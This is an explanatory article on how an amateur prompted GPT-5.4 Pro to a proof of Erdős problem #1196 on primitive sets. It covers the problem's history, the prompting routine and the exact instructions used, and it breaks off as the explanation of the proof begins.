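# How Liam Price prompted GPT-5.4 Pro to a proof of Erdős problem #1196

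## The problem about primitive sets and what was known before April 2026

On 13 April 2026 Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced mathematical training, gave an open problem about whole numbers to GPT-5.4 Pro, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers. The model worked for about 80 minutes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem*, and returned a correct proof of a 1966 conjecture. The problem is number 1196 in mathematician Thomas Bloom's online catalogue of questions posed by Paul Erdős (1913–1996). It concerns what number theorists call primitive sets.

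### Primitive sets and the Erdős sum

A primitive set is a set of whole numbers above 1 in which no number divides another. The set {2, 3, 55} is primitive, but {2, 3, 54} is not, because 2 divides 54. For any k ≥ 1, the numbers with exactly k prime factors, counting repeats, form a primitive set. The primes are the case k = 1, and the case k = 2 gives 4, 6, 9, 10, 14 and so on. The whole numbers from 1,001 to 2,000 also form a primitive set, since doubling any of them gives a number above 2,000.

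A divisibility chain is a sequence in which each number divides the next, such as 2, 4, 12, 60. A primitive set contains at most one member of any such chain, because the smaller of any two numbers in a chain divides the larger. Nearly every argument about primitive sets uses this fact.

The study of primitive sets grew out of the older study of abundant numbers. A number is abundant if its proper divisors add up to more than the number itself, as those of 12 do (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 6 = 16). Harold Davenport proved by analytic methods that abundant numbers make up a definite positive share of all numbers. Erdős soon found an elementary proof that used only the abundant numbers with no smaller abundant divisor, and mathematicians then began to study sets of this kind for their own sake.

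Erdős (1935), in *Note on sequences of integers*, observed that no primitive set has more than n members up to 2n. Every number is a power of 2 times an odd number, and there are only n odd numbers up to 2n, so among any n + 1 numbers two share the same odd part and the smaller divides the larger. For large N, a primitive set therefore contains at most about half of the numbers up to N. Sarvadaman Chowla, Davenport and Erdős had guessed that this share tends to zero as N grows. Abram Besicovitch proved them wrong in 1934 with primitive sets whose share returns close to one half for larger and larger N.

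Because counting elements gives such different results for dense blocks and sparse sets, Erdős used another measure. The Erdős sum of a primitive set A, written f(A), is the sum of 1/(a log a) over all a in A, where log is the natural logarithm. For {2, 3, 55} it is 0.7213 + 0.3034 + 0.0045, or about 1.029.

For the primes the sum is about 1.6366. It converges slowly, and the primes above 1,000 still contribute roughly 0.145. For consecutive numbers from x to y, the sum is close to log log y − log log x. For the block from 1,001 to 2,000, this is 2.028 − 1.933, or only about 0.096, which is less than the 0.124 contributed by the prime 5 alone.

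The sum over all whole numbers is infinite, but Erdős proved in the 1935 note that one fixed constant bounds f(A) for every primitive set A. It follows that the share of numbers up to N that belong to a primitive set must repeatedly fall towards zero as N grows, even if it is high at some values of N.

### The conjecture of Erdős, Sárközy and Szemerédi

The existence of a constant raises the question of its size, and here the answer depends on which sets one admits. If small numbers are allowed, the primes show that the constant is at least 1.6366. Problem #1196 is about sets that start far out. Suppose that every member of a primitive set A is at least x. Erdős, András Sárközy and Endre Szemerédi conjectured that then

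f(A) ≤ 1 + o(1),

where 1 + o(1) stands for a quantity whose excess over 1 shrinks to zero as x grows. The excess may depend on x but not on the choice of set. In other words, for any margin one cares to name, say 0.01, there should be a starting point beyond which no primitive set at all has a sum above 1.01. The condition on x is necessary, since {2, 3, 55} already exceeds 1.

*Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues, 2026), the paper by Price and seven co-authors on the new proof and its consequences, dates the conjecture to 1966. The conjecture appeared in print slightly later, in *On divisibility properties of sequences of integers* (1968), a survey by Erdős, Sárközy and Szemerédi in the proceedings of a number theory meeting in Debrecen. Some authors date it to 1968 instead.

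The survey also explains why they wanted it. In a 1966 paper they had studied sets dense enough that the sum of 1/(a log a) over members up to y grows like a constant Δ times log log y. They proved that such a set contains an infinite divisibility chain which, for arbitrarily large y, has at least about (Δ/e^γ) log log y members up to y, where γ ≈ 0.5772 is Euler's constant and e^γ ≈ 1.781. They suspected that the division by e^γ was unnecessary, and wrote that this "would probably follow" from the bound of 1 on primitive sets of large numbers. The same factor of 1.781 appears in every early attempt on the conjecture itself.

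It is not obvious that 1 is the right number. The primes above x have a sum of roughly 1/log x, and the block from x to 2x has a sum of roughly 0.69/log x; both go to zero. One might guess that every primitive set fades away like this when pushed far enough out. The numbers with exactly k prime factors do not. The smallest of them is 2^k, so for large k the whole set lies beyond any given x. Lichtman and Pomerance (2018), in *The Erdős conjecture for primitive sets*, proved that their sums stay above a fixed positive constant as k grows, and Jared Duker Lichtman then proved that they tend to 1. In 2024 Ofir Gorodetsky, Lichtman and Mo Dick Wong found how fast: the sum is

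1 − (c + o(1)) k²/2^k, with c ≈ 0.0656,

where o(1) now shrinks as k grows. The sums start at 1.6366 for the primes, reach their lowest value at k = 6, and for large k approach 1 from below. At k = 20, where the smallest member is 1,048,576, the leading term of the shortfall is about 0.000025. Beyond every starting point, then, there are primitive sets with a sum as close to 1 as one likes, and no bound lower than 1 could be true. The open half of the problem was whether anything could do better than these sets.

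### Erdős's argument of 1935

The usual first step, which dates back to the 1935 note, is to replace each number a in the set with a family of its multiples and then compare how much of the number line the families occupy.

Let P(a) be the largest prime factor of a. The family of a consists of a itself and all products ab in which every prime factor of b is at least P(a). The family of 2 is all even numbers. The family of 3 is the odd multiples of 3, because b cannot be even. The family of 55 = 5 × 11 consists of 55 times any number not divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7.

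If the original set is primitive, these families never overlap. List the prime factors of a number n from smallest to largest. The number n belongs to the family of a exactly when the prime factors of a are the first few entries in that list. If n belonged to the families of two different members of the set, the prime factors of both members would start the same list, so the smaller member would divide the larger, which is impossible in a primitive set. Quanta Magazine's *Graduate Student's Side Project Proves Prime Number Conjecture* reports that Lichtman compared this to a dictionary, in which words are filed by their first letters. The prime factors correspond to the letters.

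The families do not overlap, so their densities (their long-run shares of all whole numbers) add up to at most 1. The density of a's family is 1/a times the product of (1 − 1/p) over all primes p below P(a). Franz Mertens proved in the nineteenth century that this product is close to 1/(e^γ log P(a)), so 1/(a log P(a)) is about e^γ times the family's density. Since P(a) is no larger than a, 1/(a log a) is no larger than 1/(a log P(a)). Adding up 1/(a log a) over the whole set therefore gives an f(A) of at most about e^γ, or 1.781.

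Worked out for {2, 3, 55}, the figures are these:

| Member a | 1/(a log a) | Family of multiples | Density | 1.781 × density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.7213 | all even numbers | 0.5000 | 0.8905 |
| 3 | 0.3034 | odd multiples of 3 | 0.1667 | 0.2968 |
| 55 | 0.0045 | 55 times numbers free of 2, 3, 5 and 7 | 0.0042 | 0.0074 |
| Total | 1.0293 | | 0.6708 | 1.1948 |

The entry for 3 is slightly smaller than the true term because Mertens' theorem is only approximate for small primes. The inequality holds for all composite numbers.

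Small primes also made it hard to get a clean constant for all primitive sets. Erdős and Zhenxiang Zhang worked out that the original argument gave 2.886, Guy Robin lowered this to 2.77, and in 1993 Erdős and Zhang reached 1.84 by another method. In 2018 Lichtman and Pomerance finally proved that f(A) is below e^γ, about 1.781, for every primitive set. These difficulties disappear for sets of large numbers, the case that matters in #1196, and Alexeev and colleagues point out that the bound e^γ + o(1) was already implicit in the 1935 note. Erdős had therefore in effect had this bound for three decades when the three Hungarians conjectured that the constant could be lowered to 1.

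### Lichtman's theorem and the bound of 1.399

The next advance came from work on a different question. In the 1980s Erdős asked whether the primes have the largest Erdős sum of all primitive sets, including those that contain small numbers. Lichtman began thinking about this in 2018 as an undergraduate at Dartmouth College, advised by Carl Pomerance. Together they proved an upper bound of 1.781, which is less than 10% above the primes' sum of 1.6366.

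One way to close the gap is to group the members of a primitive set by smallest prime factor. If, for each prime p, the members with smallest prime factor p never add more to the sum than p would alone, then no primitive set has a larger sum than the primes. The 1935 argument proves this for p whenever Mertens' approximation errs in the right direction at p. Lichtman and Pomerance checked that it does for the first hundred million odd primes. But it errs in the wrong direction at p = 2 and at infinitely many other primes, so the approach needed a better bound than the 1935 argument gives.

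In *A proof of the Erdős primitive set conjecture*, Lichtman (2023) found the saving in the step that replaces a by its largest prime factor, P(a). This step loses nothing when a is prime, because a and P(a) are then the same. For a number built from small primes it loses a great deal, so the true sum is far below the bound. The difficult cases are composites whose largest prime factor is nearly as large as they are, such as twice a large prime. The step loses almost nothing for these either, and if a primitive set could consist of them alone, the argument could not improve on 1.781.

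Lichtman showed that a primitive set cannot contain too many of these awkward composites, for which the exponent v in a = P(a)^(1+v) is small. When all the exponents in a set are below some v less than 1, he attached further families of multiples to each member, allowing extra factors built from certain primes smaller than P(a). In Quanta Magazine's example, 618 = 2 × 3 × 103, the multiplier in the 1935 argument has no prime factor below 103, but in Lichtman's it may also contain a 5. If the set is primitive, the additional families do not overlap with each other or with the original ones. Together they occupy about 1/√v times as much room as the original families. Since the total cannot exceed 1, the original families can occupy at most about √v.

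For a number a with exponent v, the 1935 bound can be multiplied by 1/(1 + v), because log a = (1 + v) log P(a). The worst case is a set that reaches the limit of √v at every v from 0 to 1. Weighting each increment of √v by 1/(1 + v) gives the integral of 1/(2√v (1 + v)) from 0 to 1, which is π/4, or about 0.785. This lowers the overall bound from 1.781 to 1.781 × 0.785 ≈ 1.399.

This was enough to settle the question about the primes. For each odd prime p, Lichtman proved that if p is missing from the set, the members whose smallest prime factor is p contribute less than 0.901 times what p would. Replacing them with p therefore raises the sum. The prime 2 needed a separate argument, which showed that a primitive set without 2 has a sum below 1.60, less than the 1.6366 for the primes. The margin is thin, and James Maynard, Lichtman's doctoral adviser at Oxford, told Quanta Magazine that he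 could not say whether luck played a part. Lichtman posted the proof in February 2022, and it appeared in a journal in June 2023.

For #1196, the same method gave f(A) ≤ 1.399 + o(1), which left a gap of about 40 percent. This bound was the first substantial progress on the conjecture and was still the best known when Price submitted the problem.

### Where the opening move got stuck

Restating the 1935 argument in terms of paths makes the obstacle easier to see. Dividing a number repeatedly by its largest prime factor gives a path down to 1, such as 60, 12, 4, 2, 1. Each number on this path divides the one before it, and the numbers on it are exactly those whose families contain 60. The claim that the families do not overlap therefore means that a primitive set contains at most one number from each such path.

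But the path from 60 misses most of the divisors of 60. It never touches 6, so the argument does not use the fact that 6 and 60 cannot both belong to a primitive set. Lichtman called the sets that pass this weaker test "L-primitive", with L for lexicographic, and {6, 60} is one. He then proved that e^γ, about 1.781, is the best possible bound for L-primitive sets of large numbers, because some of them have sums as close to it as one likes. More careful estimates therefore could not have brought the original argument's bound below 1.781. To get to 1, a proof had to use more of the definition of a primitive set.

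In the blog post *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains*, which shares its title with the paper he wrote with Price and the others, Tao (2026) explains where the factor e^γ comes from. Repeatedly dividing a number by its largest prime factor tends to lead to numbers whose own largest prime factor is smaller than is typical for their size. The natural weight for such paths is close to 1/(a log P(a)), and replacing it with 1/(a log a) introduces the factor e^γ. The proof of April 2026 avoids this replacement by choosing at random which factor to remove.

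In the discussion thread of Bloom's *Erdős Problem #1196*, Tao first suggested that earlier authors had gone wrong by moving the problem into a continuous setting. Another participant objected that the arguments of Erdős and Lichtman were, if anything, too discrete, because they cut the whole numbers into separate pieces instead of spreading weights over them. Tao then restated his point, saying that earlier work had kept track of little more than a number's size and its largest prime factor.

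Lichtman's approach had been to track more prime factors. The 1.399 bound also uses the second-largest prime factor, and Lichtman wrote in the thread that he had long hoped to extend this step to the k largest, with the full structure emerging as k grew. But each additional prime adds a dimension to the worst-case calculation, so the single integral that gives π/4 becomes an optimisation over k-dimensional integrals, which Lichtman called "quite complicated". He had periodically put the question to Noam Brown at OpenAI, and more recently to Freddie Manners at Google DeepMind, with mixed results for small k.

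## How Price and Barreto worked on Erdős problems before this one

Price knew nothing of this history when he submitted the problem, according to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem—by asking AI*. He had spent several months giving ChatGPT open problems from Bloom's catalogue, often with Kevin Barreto, a mathematics undergraduate at Cambridge. By April 2026 they had worked out a routine, retracted one public claim, and solved at least two problems with no known earlier solution.

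Price lives in southwest England. *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reports that he has not yet been to university, while Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that he studied some mathematics in college and left before finishing. Both can be true if "college" means a British school for sixteen- to eighteen-year-olds. Price says he does not know enough mathematics to verify the proofs the models give him.

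Barreto knew more mathematics than Price. By seventeen he was reading new research in analytic number theory, according to a profile in Varsity, a Cambridge student newspaper. He had no Olympiad background, failed his first-year exams, took a year away, and then passed them with a lower second. In November 2025 he saw that Harmonic, an AI start-up, had partly solved an Erdős problem with its system Aristotle, and he guessed that an undergraduate might be able to solve some of the easier ones. By early December he had solved one without AI and partly solved another, and Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, had congratulated him. The Decoder reported in April 2026 that Barreto had said he would soon join OpenAI's AI for Science team, which gives him a stake in how people see the company's models.

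The two became friends in the summer of 2025 on a Discord chat server about AI.

### What "open" means on the Erdős Problems site

Bloom, who is now at the University of Manchester, started his list in early 2023 for his own use, because he found it hard to keep track of which Erdős problems people had solved and which they had forgotten. He put a couple of hundred of them on a website, using Python code that ChatGPT wrote, and kept adding more. Erdős often stated his questions loosely, so Bloom also had to decide on the most sensible version of each.

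In August 2025 he added a discussion thread to every problem, and both professionals and amateurs took part. Wouter van Doorn, who works in customer service support and almost completed a master's degree in mathematics, posted progress on #1102 that November. Tao replied the same day that he had found a flaw, but van Doorn convinced him there was none.

The label "open" on the site means only that Bloom knows of no published solution. The open problems carry a notice that he may have missed some literature, with a request to search for it before putting serious effort into a problem. From the start of 2024 to August 2025, 111 problems on the site went from "open" to "solved", and some of those solutions were years old. By the second half of 2026, Quanta Magazine counted 565 solved problems and 652 open ones.

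Solutions get overlooked because many of the problems are minor. A mathematician who solves one may not think it worth a paper, or may solve it in passing without knowing that Erdős posed it. For example, Google's Gemini model found an offhand remark in a 1981 paper that had already resolved #1089 (Howlett, 2026, *AI uncovers solutions to Erdős problems, moving closer to transforming math*).

### The literature finds of October 2025

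One evening in October 2025, Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, came across #339 on Bloom's site and thought it looked too easy to still be open. He put it into ChatGPT, which he had begun using to search the literature, and it returned a reference to a solution. He contacted Mark Sellke, a mathematician who had recently gone on leave to work for OpenAI. Howlett reports that they used ChatGPT to find lost solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another eleven.

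This was useful work, but OpenAI researchers announced it by saying that the model had "found" solutions to open problems, which suggested that it had solved them itself. The word "found" was technically accurate, according to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdos problem*, but the model had found the solutions in existing papers and had not worked out any new proof. On 17 October Bloom called the announcement "a dramatic misrepresentation" on X. He wrote that GPT-5 had located papers he had not known about, and that his label had only ever meant that he did not know of a solution. He also praised the model as a tool for searching the literature.

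After this, supporting a claim that AI had solved an open problem required a search for earlier solutions as well as a correct proof. A forum participant with the username KoishiChan was especially good at finding such solutions. The search has to go well beyond papers that mention Erdős. For example, #397, one of several problems for which GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs around January 2026, turned out to be a question from China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026). Between October 2025 and February 2026, AI tools helped move about 100 problems into the "solved" column, mostly through literature search.

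### From random problems to a routine

In late 2025, Price and Barreto began giving the free version of ChatGPT open problems picked at random from the site. An AI researcher later gave each of them a ChatGPT Pro subscription to encourage their "vibe mathing". Scientific American does not name the researcher or date the gift, but the pair were using GPT-5.2 Pro by 4 January 2026.

In December, Price and Barreto were giving GPT-5.2 problems in batches. They noticed early on that the model made little progress if they told it that nobody knew the answer. Barreto told Quanta Magazine that they therefore learned to prompt it by "gaslighting it into thinking the problem is easier than it actually is". Neither has published a controlled comparison of the two kinds of prompt, so the only evidence for the effect is their impression from many runs.

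Price also developed a way to filter the answers. He asked a chatbot for a solution, then asked for a check in a fresh conversation, where the model had only the written argument and not the exchange that led to it. He repeated this until he had something that looked workable. AI companies automate the same kind of loop. The test is weak because, as Castelvecchi notes, language models miss many errors in proofs and report some that do not exist. Price still needed people to judge what was left, and Barreto helped him find mathematicians who were able and willing to do so.

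They checked some proofs more rigorously with Harmonic's Aristotle. It can turn an informal argument into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every step.

### Problem #333, already solved in 1977

Their first apparent success was #333, a question about sums of sets of integers. According to Varsity, GPT-5.2 solved it without human intervention. Barreto had Aristotle formalize the proof in Lean, then posted it to Bloom's site early on Christmas morning. He wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, this was the first time a language model had fully autonomously resolved an Erdős problem before any human had.

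A few hours later another user pointed out that Erdős himself had resolved the problem in a 1977 paper. The Lean check could not have caught this because it tests whether a proof is valid, not whether the result is new. Barreto admitted the mistake, which came two months after the October episode, and asked everyone on the site to put more effort into literature searches for problems marked as open. He added that he had "fallen for this twice now".

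### Problem #728, solved at the second request

Ten days later they had a better candidate, problem #728, which asks how far a + b can exceed n if a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)!. Here n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. An excess of 2 is possible with a = 5, b = 3 and n = 6, because 5! × 3! = 720 divides 6! × 2! = 1,440. The same excess fails with a = 6, b = 4 and n = 8, because 6! × 4! = 17,280 does not divide 8! × 2! = 80,640.

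As Bloom's site then stated it, the question was vague. Without some limit on a and b, it is easy to find examples with an enormous excess, and it was unclear what limit Erdős had in mind. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) describes the next three days. On 4 January Barreto announced a Lean proof of one reading of the question, which Aristotle had built from an informal argument by GPT-5.2 Pro. People in the thread discussed what Erdős must have meant, agreed on a different version, and classed the proof as a partial result. On 5 January Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could be upgraded to that version. The response was that it could, and on 6 January Aristotle produced a formal proof from that response.

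For any positive constants C₁ < C₂, the theorem gives infinitely many examples in which a and b lie between fixed fractions of n and the excess lies between C₁ log n and C₂ log n.

The proof sets n = 2m, b = m and a = m + k, so that the excess is k. The division then works if, for every prime p, adding m to itself in base p produces at least as many carries as the exponent of the highest power of p dividing any of the numbers m + 1 to m + k. By a theorem of Ernst Kummer, the number of carries is the exponent of p in the binomial coefficient (2m)!/(m!)². Primes above 2k always meet this condition. For smaller primes, a typical m produces many carries, and one of the next k numbers is only rarely divisible by an unusually high power of p. When M is large, the exceptions are too few to include every number between M and 2M, so some m in that range works for every prime.

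For a time, people on the forum believed that the second proof had used a human's mathematical observation. Barreto explained that it had not, and Tao vouched for this. The Decoder quotes Tao as saying that AI had solved the problem "more or less autonomously" after some initial feedback. The qualification is fair because, although the model and Aristotle supplied the proof, mathematicians had to discuss what needed proving, and Barreto had to take their conclusion back to the model.

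KoishiChan searched for an earlier solution and this time found none, but the method was familiar. Carl Pomerance, who had advised Lichtman at Dartmouth, had used carries to study divisors of the same binomial coefficients in 2015. When forum participants asked him about the new proof, he replied on 11 January that a modification of his old argument should give a similar result, and he then wrote up the modified version. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* classes #728 as open but minor, and Castelvecchi describes some of the pair's early solutions as reworkings of known techniques.

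AI systems solved two related problems, #729 and #401, on 10 and 11 January. Both could be solved with variations of the #728 argument. Sothanaphan does not name the people who ran the systems.

### Problems #205 and #851

The next result the site credited to the pair concerns sums with a power of 2. 127 is not a power of 2 plus a prime, because subtracting 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 from it always leaves a composite number. But 127 = 4 + 123, and 123 = 3 × 41 has only two prime factors. Problem #205 asks whether every sufficiently large n is a power of 2 plus some number m with few prime factors, where "few" means fewer than log log m, counting repeats.

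The answer is no. *Problem #205*, a copy of the site's entry from January 2026, credits the proof to Barreto and "Leeham", evidently Price's username, with the help of ChatGPT and Aristotle. They showed that for infinitely many n, subtracting any power of 2 leaves a number with at least about √(log n / log log n) prime factors, which grows much faster than log log n. The entry does not give the version of ChatGPT or the number of prompts, and it cites no earlier solution.

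Barreto is also the first-named author of a 2026 paper that answers #1051, on when certain infinite sums are irrational. The solution seems to have come from a Google DeepMind sweep of the catalogue, judging by *LeanMarathon* (2026), which used the paper to test a system for turning proofs into Lean.

Problem #851 is closely related to #205. Nikolai Romanoff proved in 1934 that a positive share of all whole numbers are a power of 2 plus a prime, and Erdős showed that a positive share of the odd numbers are not. Problem #851 replaces the prime with a number that has at most r prime factors. The question is whether, for any share below 100 percent, such as 99 or 99.9 percent, some fixed r is enough to cover that share of all whole numbers. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 851* states this question in Lean.

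In the discussion thread for #1196, Price contrasted that problem, which had taken a single prompt and 80 minutes, with #851. For #851, he had to prompt the model to continue more than 20 times, and the reasoning had taken perhaps 15 to 20 hours in total, or eleven to fifteen times as long. He did not say in that comment which model he had used or whether anyone had confirmed the result.

Neither Price nor Barreto has published how many problems they tried without success, but the number is probably large because they worked through the catalogue in batches. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* reported in January 2026 that a database of AI attempts on Erdős problems, kept by Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven, showed a success rate of one to two percent. At that rate, one solution would take 50 to 100 attempts on average, though the pair's prompting and repeated checks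 may have given them better odds than most.

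## The prompt and the run of 13 April 2026

Price's attempt on #1196 began like the many that failed. He told Scientific American that on an idle Monday afternoon he was giving Erdős problems to the AI, as he sometimes does, to see what it would produce. He "didn't know what the problem was". BBC Mundo's *El matemático que llevaba 7 años trabajando en descifrar un enigma* (September 2026) gives the date as 13 April, which was a Monday.

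The conjecture in #1196 is stated precisely, unlike #728, so Price could paste it in without understanding it or knowing its history. Some of that history is on Bloom's site, where the entry for the problem names the three mathematicians who posed it and gives the best earlier bound.

### The afternoon

Price sent GPT-5.4 Pro one message containing the statement, with instructions before and after it. ChatGPT displayed a reasoning time of 80 minutes and 17 seconds. The model produced the proof from this single prompt, without follow-up guidance.

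According to The Decoder, the model then took about another 30 minutes to write up the proof as a paper in LaTeX, the typesetting language that mathematicians use. Altogether it worked for about 110 minutes. The instructions in Price's first message do not mention a paper, so he presumably asked for it separately. If so, "one-shot" describes the proof rather than the whole conversation.

The chat link's identifier suggests roughly when the run took place. It begins with 69dd1c83, which is 5:40 p.m. British time on 13 April when read as a hexadecimal Unix timestamp. Another ChatGPT link in the problem's discussion thread decodes the same way to 17 April, the date its creator gives for that conversation. If Price made his link after he had the paper, he sent the prompt by about 3:50 p.m. If the timestamp instead marks the start of the conversation, the proof arrived at about 7 p.m.

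The result was slightly stronger than the question required. The conjecture needs only an excess over 1 that shrinks to zero, however slowly. As heise online's *Creative solution* points out, the new proof also gives a rate:

f(A) ≤ 1 + O(1/log x).

This means that, for some fixed constant C, the sum is at most 1 + C/log x for every primitive set beyond x. Squaring x doubles log x, so raising x from a million to a trillion halves the C/log x term.

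Price could not judge the argument himself. He told Scientific American that the model had produced "what looked like a right solution", and he called it a "(supposed) solution" in the discussion thread on Bloom's site. He sent it to Barreto, who saw that it was unusual and alerted specialists.

### The instructions

A reader of the chat copied Price's instructions into pr337h4m's *Amateur armed with ChatGPT solves an Erdős problem*, a discussion on the technology forum Hacker News. The instructions are 50 words long, with 39 before the pasted statement and 11 after it.

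The message opens with "don't search the internet". A model that follows this instruction has to work out an argument instead of looking one up, a distinction OpenAI's researchers had blurred in October 2025. A search would also probably have found Bloom's page, which labelled the problem "open", and Price and Barreto believed that label would hold the model back.

Price asked the model not to search the internet. When Tao later proposed repeat runs, he suggested turning internet access off, which is a stronger safeguard. Neither measure removes what the model learned in training, which may well include Lichtman's papers.

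Price then told the model that this was a test of how well it could write "non-trivial, novel and creative proofs". He did not mention Erdős, a conjecture or an open problem in these fifty words. People who set a test usually know the answer, so the framing fits the pair's habit of making a problem look easier than it is. Price was also asking for a proof rather than a survey of known bounds or a numerical experiment.

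The only mathematical information in the instructions is the subject, "number theory and primitive sets". Price put this phrase in quotation marks and probably copied it from the subject tags on Bloom's site.

The central request is for "a full unconditional proof or disproof", and the word "full" excludes partial results. Lowering the bound from 1.399 to 1.3 would have been publishable progress on #1196, and a proof for only some kinds of primitive set might have been too, but neither would have answered the question.

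A proof is unconditional if it rests only on results that mathematicians have already proved. A conditional theorem has the form "if H is true, then so is T", where H is unproved. For example, a mathematician following Lichtman's plan to track the k largest prime factors could assume that the plan's unsolved optimisation problems have the hoped-for answer for every k, and try to deduce the conjecture from that. Even if the deduction were valid, the hard part would remain undone. A model that is free to assume whatever it needs can give a valid argument for almost anything, and the word "unconditional" rules out such assumptions.

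Allowing a disproof mattered because nobody knew on 13 April whether the conjecture was true. An undiscovered family of primitive sets might still have refuted it. The family would have needed sets that start beyond any given number and have sums exceeding 1 by some fixed margin, so a single set with a sum above 1 would not have been enough.

A negative answer was a real possibility. Besicovitch had refuted an earlier guess about primitive sets in 1934, and Price and Barreto's own answer to #205 was "no". If the conjecture had been false, asking only for a proof would probably have produced a faulty argument. By asking for either a proof or a disproof, Price also avoided telling the model which outcome anyone expected. Tao noticed in the summary of the model's reasoning that it began to search for counterexamples partway through, then returned to looking for a proof.

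After the pasted statement, Price ended the message with a reminder, beginning "REMEMBER", that the argument "may require non-trivial, creative and novel elements". He used the same three adjectives as before in a different order and repeated "unconditional". The word "may" allows for an ordinary proof.

In his prompt, Price did not suggest a method, name a theorem or break the problem into steps, nor did he ask the model to check its work or invite it to admit failure. A model given such a prompt may well write what looks like a complete proof whether or not it has found one, so looking right was only weak evidence that the answer was correct.

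### The pasted statement

How much help the model had also depends on what Price pasted between the instructions. The copy on Hacker News has a placeholder there, and Alexeev and colleagues link to the chat instead of quoting it, so neither gives the full wording. Readers describe the pasted statement as about twenty lines, or nine sentences, long, and one mentions tagged lemmas.

That is more than the problem needs, since Bloom's site states it in one sentence, including the definition of a primitive set. The rest of what Price pasted could have been harmless, such as a longer explanation of the notation, or it could have contained known results that the model could use.

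One possible source is the rest of the site's entry. Besides the question, Bloom lists Lichtman's bound of 1.399 and the results on numbers with exactly k prime factors. The entry as it stood in June 2026 has about six sentences, not counting the account of the solution. If Price pasted in an earlier version, the prompt included the fact that the best possible constant lay between 1 and 1.399. This would have helped orient the model and ruled out any attempt to prove a bound below 1. But it would not have given the model a method, since Lichtman's bound came from the approach that had stalled.

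Lemmas, smaller results used as steps towards a larger one, could have helped more, depending on what they stated. A standard estimate for sums over primes would have saved the model a little work, though it could probably have produced the estimate unaided. But a lemma about a random divisibility chain and its chance of hitting a given number would have revealed the main idea.

The statement very probably contained nothing of the second kind. The proof relies on a random chain built from the von Mangoldt function, a standard weight on the powers of primes. Tao, who had access to the chat, wrote at length in the discussion thread about where the model had got this idea and could not find the answer in the published reasoning. If Price had pasted the idea in, its source would have been clear to Tao. Alexeev and colleagues, who include Tao and Lichtman, likewise attribute the initial proof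 to "an autonomous run" of GPT-5.4 Pro. Price and Barreto are also among the authors and have an interest in that description, but the paper links to the chat, so readers can check the description against the prompt.

Price's background also suggests that he did not devise a helpful lemma himself, since he cannot verify the model's proofs. Any lemmas in the statement probably came from Bloom's site, a paper or another conversation with an AI system. The prompt may still have included smaller help of this kind, and without its full wording one cannot say that the model started from the question alone.

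### Press accounts that differ from the record

Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026) reports that Price gave GPT-5.4 Pro the problem statement "without other information". This omits the fifty words of instructions. The description is more accurate if "information" means mathematical hints, since the instructions contain none beyond the name of the subject, but the article still doesn't say what the pasted statement contained. It also describes Price as an amateur mathematician from the US, although he lives in England.

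A more misleading version appears in Digital Today, a South Korean outlet, which drew on a report by the website Gigazine. Lee writes in *Unsolved math problem solved with ChatGPT hint after 60 years* that Price first let ChatGPT generate ideas freely, without starting from a proof, and then selected and refined the results. The prompt shows that Price asked for a full proof or disproof from the outset, and the model returned its proof in a single response. Mathematicians reworked the argument afterwards, and the article may have conflated their work with his. The word "hint" in its title also understates what the model supplied.

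heise online correctly reports a single prompt but quotes Price as saying "I don't even know what this problem is." The interview it cites has him speaking in the past tense about the moment when he entered the problem. The article is a translation from German, so the remark had probably passed from English into German and back. In its new form it suggests that he still did not know what he had solved when he spoke to the reporter.

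### The shared chat

At first, readers had Price's brief description of the run but not the exact prompt. Then Tao wrote in the discussion thread that it would be interesting to publish the model's traces, to see whether it had tried many nearby approaches by brute force, and someone replied with a link to the chat. The shared page contains the prompt, the thinking time, the model's answer and a summary of its reasoning, which one participant described as 55 pages long. Alexeev and colleagues later cited the chat in a footnote as the origin of the first proof of their main theorem.

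Such a record is uncommon. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), which introduces a benchmark of 68 open Erdős problems, lists the weaknesses of most evidence that AI can solve open problems. One is that the prompts and interactions behind the results are unpublished, so nobody can tell how much human insight guided the search. This objection largely does not apply to #1196, because readers can see in the chat that the proof followed one message and that Price's instructions contained no strategy.

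The chat is less informative about the other weaknesses on their list. It gives the thinking time but not the amount of computing, which leaves the cost unclear. Commenters in pr337h4m's thread put the price of a ChatGPT Pro subscription at 100 or 200 dollars a month. The chat also can't be used to assess reporting bias, which arises when people announce successes and not failures, because it documents only the conversation that worked. Any earlier failed attempts at #1196, by Price or anyone else, would be in other conversations.

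Several readers of the Hacker News thread reused the published prompt within hours. One reported that GPT-5.5 Pro, a newer model, returned a proof with the same error term, of order 1/log x, after 17 minutes. Another received an answer after 20 minutes but did not know enough mathematics to tell whether it was correct. A third, also using a Pro model, got an answer at once with no visible reasoning and wondered whether the system had stored an earlier response or switched to a different model. A fourth tried the free version of ChatGPT and did not get close to a proof.

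These trials are weak evidence of how reliably the prompt works. The readers chose whether to report their results, and none said an expert had checked the answers. The solution was also online by then, with only Price's opening instruction to keep the models from looking it up.

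## How the proof works

The proof uses a random process that starts at a whole number and repeatedly divides the current number by one of its factors. The numbers it visits form a divisibility chain, so at most one of them can belong to a given primitive set. Suppose the process visits each large number n with probability close to 1/(n log n). Adding these probabilities over a primitive set then gives roughly the set's Erdős sum, and the total cannot exceed 1. The hard part is choosing the factors so that the process has these probabilities.

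### The LYM inequality

Combinatorialists have long used random chains to bound families of sets. One such bound is the Lubell-Yamamoto-Meshalkin (LYM) inequality, which applies to a family of subsets of N objects in which no subset contains another. If each subset S in the family contributes 1 divided by the number of all subsets of the N objects that have the same size as S, the contributions add up to at most 1.

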